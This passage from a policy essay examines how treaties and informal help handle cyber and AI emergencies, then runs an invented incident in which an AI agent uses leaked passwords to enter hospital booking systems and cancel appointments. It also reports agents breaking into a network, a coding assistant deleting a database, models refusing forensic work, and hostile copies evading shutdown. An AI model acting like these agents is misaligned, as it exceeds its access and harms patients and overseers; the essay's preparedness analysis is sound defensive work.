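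Spain gave Costa Rica software that its intelligence service had developed to block ransomware. Microsoft, Israel and the United States also helped within the first weeks. Larger support took longer, with the United States announcing $25 million for Costa Rica's cyber defences in March 2023. Costa Rica had joined the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, but that treaty deals with criminal evidence and does not provide for repairing a ministry's network. The help was based on Costa Rica's consent and on gifts and contracts.

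One part of Costa Rica's response did come from disaster law. On 8 May, his first day in office, President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency under the statute the country uses for floods and earthquakes. This let the emergency commission spend money and buy equipment without the usual procedures. The finance ministry had been in difficulty since 18 April, and the change of government was probably one reason the declaration took 20 days. A ministry that can use an existing emergency law for a computer failure does not need to wait for an AI law, but someone still has to decide to use the existing one.

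Attackers shut down Albanian government websites and online services on 15 July 2022. The FBI later found that they had been inside the network for about 14 months. Albania hired Microsoft to lead the investigation soon after the attack, and by early September the US government reported that its staff had been working there for weeks. Albania blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations on 7 September. It then suffered a second attack, on its border-control system. That month, at Albania's invitation, an American military team began searching Albanian networks for intruders and stayed about three months.

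As a NATO member, Albania did have a mutual assistance treaty available. Its prime minister, Edi Rama, said he had considered invoking Article 5, the alliance's collective defence clause, and decided against it. Article 5 would have been a drastic step for an attack that killed nobody, and Albania was already getting the help it wanted. If invoking an AI assistance agreement looks like an accusation or an escalation, governments may likewise avoid the formal procedure and ask friendly states for help informally.

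Neither case gives much reason to think a treaty would have brought help sooner. But both countries had close ties with Washington, and both could blame criminals or a hostile state, which makes it easier for an ally to help. An AI incident may involve an accident at an American company and affect a country the United States has no particular reason to help. Nobody has tested informal help in that situation.

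### Do existing institutions make the difference?

Wilkinson and colleagues see preparation as the thing that decides how well governance works after a crisis. Their three cases support this unevenly.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 fits best. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers, staff who understood how the panic was spreading, and regular contact with one another. All the major economies suffered at once, so they shared an interest in stopping it. The G20 already existed, and governments turned an older forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the countries left out of the negotiations had rules imposed on them. They don't mention that the same regulators had failed to see the crisis coming.

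One part of that response was mutual assistance in almost the strict sense. From December 2007 the US Federal Reserve lent dollars to other central banks, which lent them on to their own commercial banks. By October 2008 it had such arrangements with 14 central banks, and the loans peaked at about $580 billion. In 2013 six central banks, including the Federal Reserve, made their arrangements permanent, and they used them within days when markets were disrupted in March 2020. This is probably the best example of an arrangement made in advance that members used when they needed it. However, it has few members, they trust one another, and the Federal Reserve can create the dollars it lends, which is easier than producing skilled AI investigators.

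WannaCry supports the argument only in part. The ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries in a day in May 2017. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, then only months old, had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response with private firms. But some hospitals switched off their systems because they had not received central advice early enough, and a lone researcher stopped the spread by registering an internet address that evening. Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw in March, but many organisations had not installed it. The attack changed little internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms, which fits their thesis. But the attack may simply have ended too quickly for governments to feel they had to act.

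COVID-19 fits the thesis poorly. WHO was more than 70 years old and had binding health regulations and an emergency committee. It declared an international emergency in January 2020 and published a strategic plan. Governments still set their own policies. Sweden relied mostly on voluntary measures, while China imposed lockdowns and mandatory quarantine. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths are several times higher. So institutions can exist and be prepared without governments following them. Wilkinson and colleagues allow for this, since they say success also depends on how leaders frame a crisis, whose authority people accept, and whether the main players' interests align.

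Four conditions are enough to explain almost any outcome in three cases. The cases also mostly concern the rules that governments wrote after a crisis, not how well they helped each other during it. They support only the modest claim that institutions make a quick response possible when members already want one. In an AI incident, the source state may not want one, because a quick response could mean shutting down one of its most valuable companies.

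### Idle treaties or useful habits?

There is a strong case that the treaties go unused. Japan did not use the assistance convention in the situation it was written for. Liberia received a mission in 2024 before it had joined the nuclear safety treaties, so membership does not seem to be necessary. Bookmiller notes that the UN coordinated the response to 45 natural disasters in 1992 and 85 in 1995. It did so on the basis of a General Assembly resolution, with no working general treaty. If governments decide whether to help regardless of treaties, diplomats could use their time better than by negotiating another convention.

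Counting invocations arguably misses most of what the treaties do. Ninety-five minutes after the Fukushima earthquake, the IAEA reached a contact point that Japan had named under the two conventions. The agency also ran a secure website for officials designated under them. By early June it had published more than 1,100 documents about the accident there, over 950 of them from Japan, along with offers of help from 22 governments. None of this required a formal request. The agency's exercises for convention members also let officials practise and get to know each other, which can help in any emergency, even if nobody mentions the convention.

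This reply is convincing about contact lists, secure websites and exercises, but not about the legal clauses. Immunity, confidentiality and the promise to hold helpers harmless depend on a request or an agreement, so help given informally lacks these protections. Nobody notices the gap until something goes wrong, such as a foreign analyst wiping a hospital's records, and by then it is too late to make a formal request.

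An AI arrangement could avoid this by making its protections the default. They would apply to any help that passed between two members' contact points unless either side declined them in writing, so no government would have to formally invoke the arrangement. Some states would dislike this, because it would bind them to pay for damage whenever an official accepted an offer by telephone. To meet that objection, the arrangement could cover advice and analysis automatically but require a signature from someone with the authority to give it for anything that changed a live system.

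The formal procedure would still be worth having for governments that are not on friendly terms. Costa Rica, Albania and Japan could rely on Washington, but a ministry in Nairobi with a failing Chinese model, or one in Tehran with a failing American one, could not rely on the company's home government in the same way. A routine form sent to a named official may be the only way for them to ask for help without creating a diplomatic event. Governments also have the least practice with these requests, so exercises should pair countries that would not normally contact each other.

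## One AI incident taken through the rules step by step

The cheapest exercise needs only paper. This one is a thought experiment with invented events and figures.

A company in state A runs an AI agent that finds earlier medical appointments for paying customers. The agent comes across staff passwords left on a public website. It uses them to enter the booking software of 40 hospitals in state B and six in state C, and it cancels other patients' appointments to free up slots. Nobody at the company told it to do this or knows about it. B has an AI institute, but C has only a two-person cyber emergency team.

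All three states have signed a treaty copied from the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, with "AI" in place of "nuclear". The drafters also had to remove "radiological" and put a small AI office in charge instead of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The article numbers stay the same.

### Hour 0: first signs

Receptionists in B find that patients in the waiting room have no booking. The same thing happens in C, where the hospitals assume their software supplier shipped a bad update. Hospitals in both countries switch to paper.

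Only Article 4, on contact points, is useful at this stage. It gives B's officials phone numbers for A and C, but nothing obliges them to call either state. The rest of the treaty's procedure starts with a request, and nobody yet knows what to request or from whom.

### Hour 2: is AI the cause?

B's institute reads the logs. One account has worked without a pause, corrected its own mistakes and changed tactics whenever the software blocked it. Within two hours, the institute concludes that an AI agent is probably responsible, but it can't tell whose. That is quick, but a victim can reach this conclusion without help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the July intrusion to an autonomous agent system four days before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.

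The copied treaty never defines an "AI accident", just as the original never defines a nuclear one, and it doesn't name anyone to decide whether one has happened. For a reactor, a radiation meter is usually enough to tell. C has no such instrument, and if it waits for proof it may never ask for help. The rule that Gomez and colleagues use at their first step, which keeps a case open while the cause is in dispute, would suit C better, because suspicion should be enough to request help.

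Judging the incident's gravity is a separate problem. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. EU rules for financial firms, which Gomez and colleagues cite as a model, use figures that a manager can check: more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, at least two member states involved, or losses above €100,000. C's health ministry could check most of these on the first day without an AI specialist.

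Article 5(c) is the best clause in the treaty for C, because it lets a member ask the office for resources to make an initial assessment. But C doesn't know that it needs an assessment, and no article requires B, which does know, to tell C. A has no duty to tell anybody either. The drafters of 1986 put notification in a separate convention, so a treaty that copies only the assistance convention leaves out the duty to notify.

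Adding the other convention would not be enough, because its duty falls on the state where the accident began, and A's government knows nothing yet. The company has the agent's records and the hospitals can see the damage, but neither has both pieces of information. Gomez and colleagues treat this kind of split as one reason to escalate before anyone has confirmed harm. The treaty would need to place a duty on whichever member recognises the danger first, as the health regulations do.

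Published deadlines show how long a warning from the company might take. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* sets a 24-hour deadline, and the company in its worked example reports after six hours. The EU's code of practice allows two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). But a company can report an incident only after noticing it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July intrusion, its agents finished breaking in on 13 July, and the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July. An alert on 27 June had already led staff to agents misusing an internal tool, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

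### Hour 12: request, reply and access

B has traced the traffic to a cloud company in A by hour 12, which is fast compared with July. B asks A to find the customer, save the logs and suspend the agent.

Article 2 sets the form of the request but no fixed deadline for A's answer, and it lets A refuse. Article 3(a) puts B in charge of assistance within B's territory, but B wants something done in A. The treaty doesn't cover who directs that work or whether A must compel the company to cooperate.

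C has now asked for help too, because B phoned it, although no rule required B to do so. The office finds B's institute on its list of experts that members could lend. B is still handling its own emergency, but the diagnosis it made for its 40 hospitals also applies to C's six. B can share what its own analysts found, but under Article 6 it cannot give C the agent's instructions if A supplied them confidentially.

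Two of B's analysts fly to C, where Article 8 gives them the same immunity as radiation specialists and lets them bring in their equipment free of tax.

Their AI tools may refuse to process the evidence. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how Hugging Face's responders tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The leading commercial models they tried first refused requests that contained real attack commands. The responders finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open model that they ran themselves, which also kept the evidence from other companies. C's two-person team is unlikely to have such a model ready. The nuclear text has no clause for this because radiation meters have no such restrictions. AI companies would have to agree beforehand to give registered responders accounts that accept such material.

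Article 2(5), on treating patients abroad, needs no alteration at all. C can use it for patients whose urgent appointments have vanished.

### Hour 72: containment

By hour 72, A's regulator has found the company, and the company suspends its agent. A determined government can move much faster once it knows which company to order. *The Law of Stop* describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models within 90 minutes. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and worldwide access returned only on 1 July. The company in A might have the same trouble separating the rogue copies of its agent from the rest, and customers in countries with no part in the incident would then lose the service.

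The victims may contain the incident before A acts. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from. B's institute could lock the agent out on the first day by cancelling the stolen passwords, and C could do the same within minutes of hearing about it. In this version of the case, the lack of a duty to share information between B and C probably does more harm than A's freedom to refuse.

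The treaty also has no rule on when the agent may run again. Article 11 covers only the end of the assistance. AI law in general has the same gap. Of the 40 AI governance instruments surveyed in *The Law of Stop*, seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containment from neutralisation, which means removing the threat itself. If people lift the containment before they have neutralised the threat, they face the same threat again. Here the company would have to delete the stolen passwords from the agent's records and correct whatever made it treat other people's bookings as obstacles. B and C should be able to check this before the company puts the agent back into use.

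### Day 30: ending and claims

C and its helpers end the assistance under Article 11. Article 8(4) requires C to return the helpers' equipment and, if they ask, to have it decontaminated as far as possible. Article 8 does not cover the digital equivalents, which would be closing the accounts that C opened for the analysts and deleting the analysts' copies of patients' records.

Thirty days may also be too soon to finish. Under the national security proposal with the 24-hour deadline, the government would start its root-cause inquiry on day 20. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after it disclosed the July intrusion. The analysts could go home on day 30, but the duty to preserve evidence would have to continue.

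The next step is to settle costs and claims. Article 7 allows A to charge B for stopping an agent that A's own company let loose. Under Article 10, C must bear the claims if B's analysts restore C's bookings from the wrong backup and patients miss treatment. The same would apply to the company's engineers if A had sent them as its official helpers. The treaty gives patients whose appointments the agent cancelled nothing beyond what national law already gives them.

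A and C might disagree about which damage the agent caused and which the repair caused. Under Article 13 they must first negotiate, and either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only after a year. If they choose arbitration and can't agree on how to organise it, they must wait up to six more months before either can ask an outsider to appoint the arbitrators. The case might not be heard for 18 months, and the logs could be gone by then.

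### If the weights are running in ten countries

Suppose thieves copied the model's weights and the agent now runs on machines in ten other countries. The first hours look the same to the hospitals. Under the test by Gomez and colleagues, the confirmed theft of a dangerous model's weights would send the case straight to escalation, but the copied treaty has no such trigger.

A's company can no longer stop the model by suspending accounts. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down a system is relatively simple while it is confined to data centres and much harder once it has spread to personal computers, because somebody first has to find the hardware. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes tools for tracing a model's origin, such as hidden marks in its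 weights, which could help ten governments confirm that they are dealing with the same model. But thieves can sometimes defeat these tools, and researchers are still studying whether the marks survive retraining.

Article 2 lets B send requests to all ten governments, and C can send another ten. Each government decides for itself whether to agree. If each had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, and the decisions were independent, the chance that all ten agreed would be 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. A country that had not joined the treaty would not even have to reply. Article 2(6) helps a little by letting the office pass on a request and coordinate the responses if B asks it to. One request should therefore go to every member at once, with a description that each country can use to search for the agent. Each member should have to search its own networks and report the result.

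The assistance would also be hard to end. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system may leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when containment relaxes. A termination notice on day 30 would mean only that nobody had seen the agent recently. Members would do better to replace the emergency measures with a fixed period of monitoring, perhaps a year, and to keep the search description up to date.

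### If A is a rival and denies involvement

In this version, A answers the request at hour 12 by denying that the agent came from its territory. Article 2(3) allows this, since a member only has to say whether it can help. The denial may be honest. OpenAI took a week to connect the July intrusion with its own agents, and A's government would know less than the company. Because an honest denial looks the same as a lie at hour 12, the treaty should require a second answer by about hour 72, after a search of the cloud company's records, with an account of what the searchers looked at.

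B would be under pressure to act before that. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which players advised the US president during a massive cyberattack. In the first turn, nobody knew who was responsible. About a week later in game time, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents. The responses they preferred depended on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and these responses were widely different and incompatible. B's cabinet would probably split in the same way on the first night.

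The copied text has an advantage here because a request under Article 2 doesn't have to assign blame. Article 5(d) also lets the office offer its good offices and carry messages between governments that are not speaking to each other. If A were China, B could describe the incident in terms Chinese officials already use. Zhang and colleagues explain that official guidelines there sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four severity levels.

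Article 2(2) is dangerous, however, if A launched the attack. It requires B to give A, where practicable, the information A needs to judge how far it can help, so B would be telling the attacker which hospitals were down and how much B's analysts had worked out. B should send a suspected state only the times and network addresses, and give fuller details to third countries through which the traffic passed. Those countries may be the only ones that help. B's analysts can still cancel the passwords themselves, so this variant is less frightening for hospital bookings than it would be for a power grid.

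### If the harm is over in nine minutes

Now suppose the agent cancels 100 appointments a minute at each of the 46 hospitals and stops after nine minutes. It has cancelled 41,400 appointments before any receptionist picks up a telephone. In July 2025, an AI coding assistant similarly erased a start-up's live database during a routine task. *StepShield* (2026) notes that the assistant's actions looked harmless until the damage was irreversible.

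The articles on containment no longer help, because there is nothing left to contain. Articles 2(5) and 8 still help with patients and visiting analysts, and the office could find people to rebuild the bookings from backups. To limit the damage itself, members would have to agree beforehand to measures that can be taken without a request.

One such measure is standing consent, which a state gives when it joins. It permits named parties to take defined actions as soon as an agreed trigger occurs, without asking again. It could work like this:

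1. Each member lists the remote actions it accepts, such as suspending one agent's account, cancelling a stolen password, blocking a network address or saving logs.
2. A contact point reports harm to an essential service and attaches an extract from the logs.
3. The company or agency named in the list acts at once and informs the governments concerned within an hour.
4. The measure lapses after 24 hours unless the state where it took effect renews it.

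In the original scenario, standing consent from A could have saved most of the 60 hours between B's request and the suspension of the agent. In the nine-minute version, consent would come too late because a person still has to send the report. Only an automatic limit would be fast enough. If the booking software froze any account that had cancelled 50 appointments, the 46 hospitals would lose 2,300 appointments instead of 41,400. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers of this kind for accidental incidents and compares them to trading halts in a falling stock market. *AIR* (2026) puts the safeguard inside the agent's loop, where it checks for an incident, contains it and repairs the damage while the agent runs. The paper contrasts its timings for each step with ordinary security breaches, which often take days to months to detect and contain.

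False alarms are the obvious objection to standing consent. *The Law of Stop* gives the example of an escalator's stop button, which anyone may press because stopping is generally safe, though an unwarranted stop can still injure riders. Standing consent should cover only actions that are easy to reverse, such as suspending one account for a day, and not withdrawing a model from every customer. An attacker might also fake a report to disable a hospital's software, so reports should count only if they come through a verified contact point.

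Governments may still dislike giving permission in advance. Chatham House recommends something similar within countries, where emergency powers would take effect automatically under defined triggers, with court limits and strict transparency. Extending these powers across a border is a bigger step, but a few willing states could take it without amending the treaty, because Article 1(2) already lets members make separate arrangements for preventing or minimising damage.

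The companies would have to take part, but they can't join a treaty between states, so they could sign side agreements with the office instead. Each company would name an emergency contact, search its logs when the office circulates a description of an agent, and show in a yearly drill that it can suspend one account without shutting out everyone else. In return, it would get a single verified channel for foreign requests and a promise that its cooperation would not be treated as an admission of fault. Companies that remember the 90-minute order of June may consider this a fair exchange.

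| Clause | Keep, alter or add | What the case suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 2(1), requests to any member | Keep | Allow requests on suspicion that AI is the cause |
| Art. 2(5), treating patients abroad | Keep | No change |
| Art. 3(a), the affected state directs help on its territory | Keep | Add that the source state directs work at the company |
| Art. 4, contact points | Keep | No change |
| Art. 5(c), initial assessment | Keep | Let the office offer one without waiting for a request |
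| Art. 2(2)–(3), information and replies | Alter | Limit what a suspected state receives; require an answer within 24 hours and a second after a log search |
| Art. 6, confidentiality | Alter | Permit warnings to others in danger |
| Art. 7, costs | Alter | No charge for stopping an agent at its source |
| Art. 10, claims | Alter | No lasting protection for whoever caused the incident |
| Art. 11, ending help | Alter | Close accounts, delete data, and let affected states check the repair before a restart |
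| Art. 13, disputes | Alter | A quick technical ruling before the year of negotiation |
| Notification | Add | A duty on the source state and on any member that sees the danger first |
| Action at source | Add | A duty to save logs and stop a particular agent that is doing harm |
| Standing consent | Add | Advance permission for defined, reversible remote actions |
| Search for copies | Add | One request to all members, each of which must search and report |
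| Company side agreements | Add | Emergency contacts, responder accounts and yearly shutdown drills |
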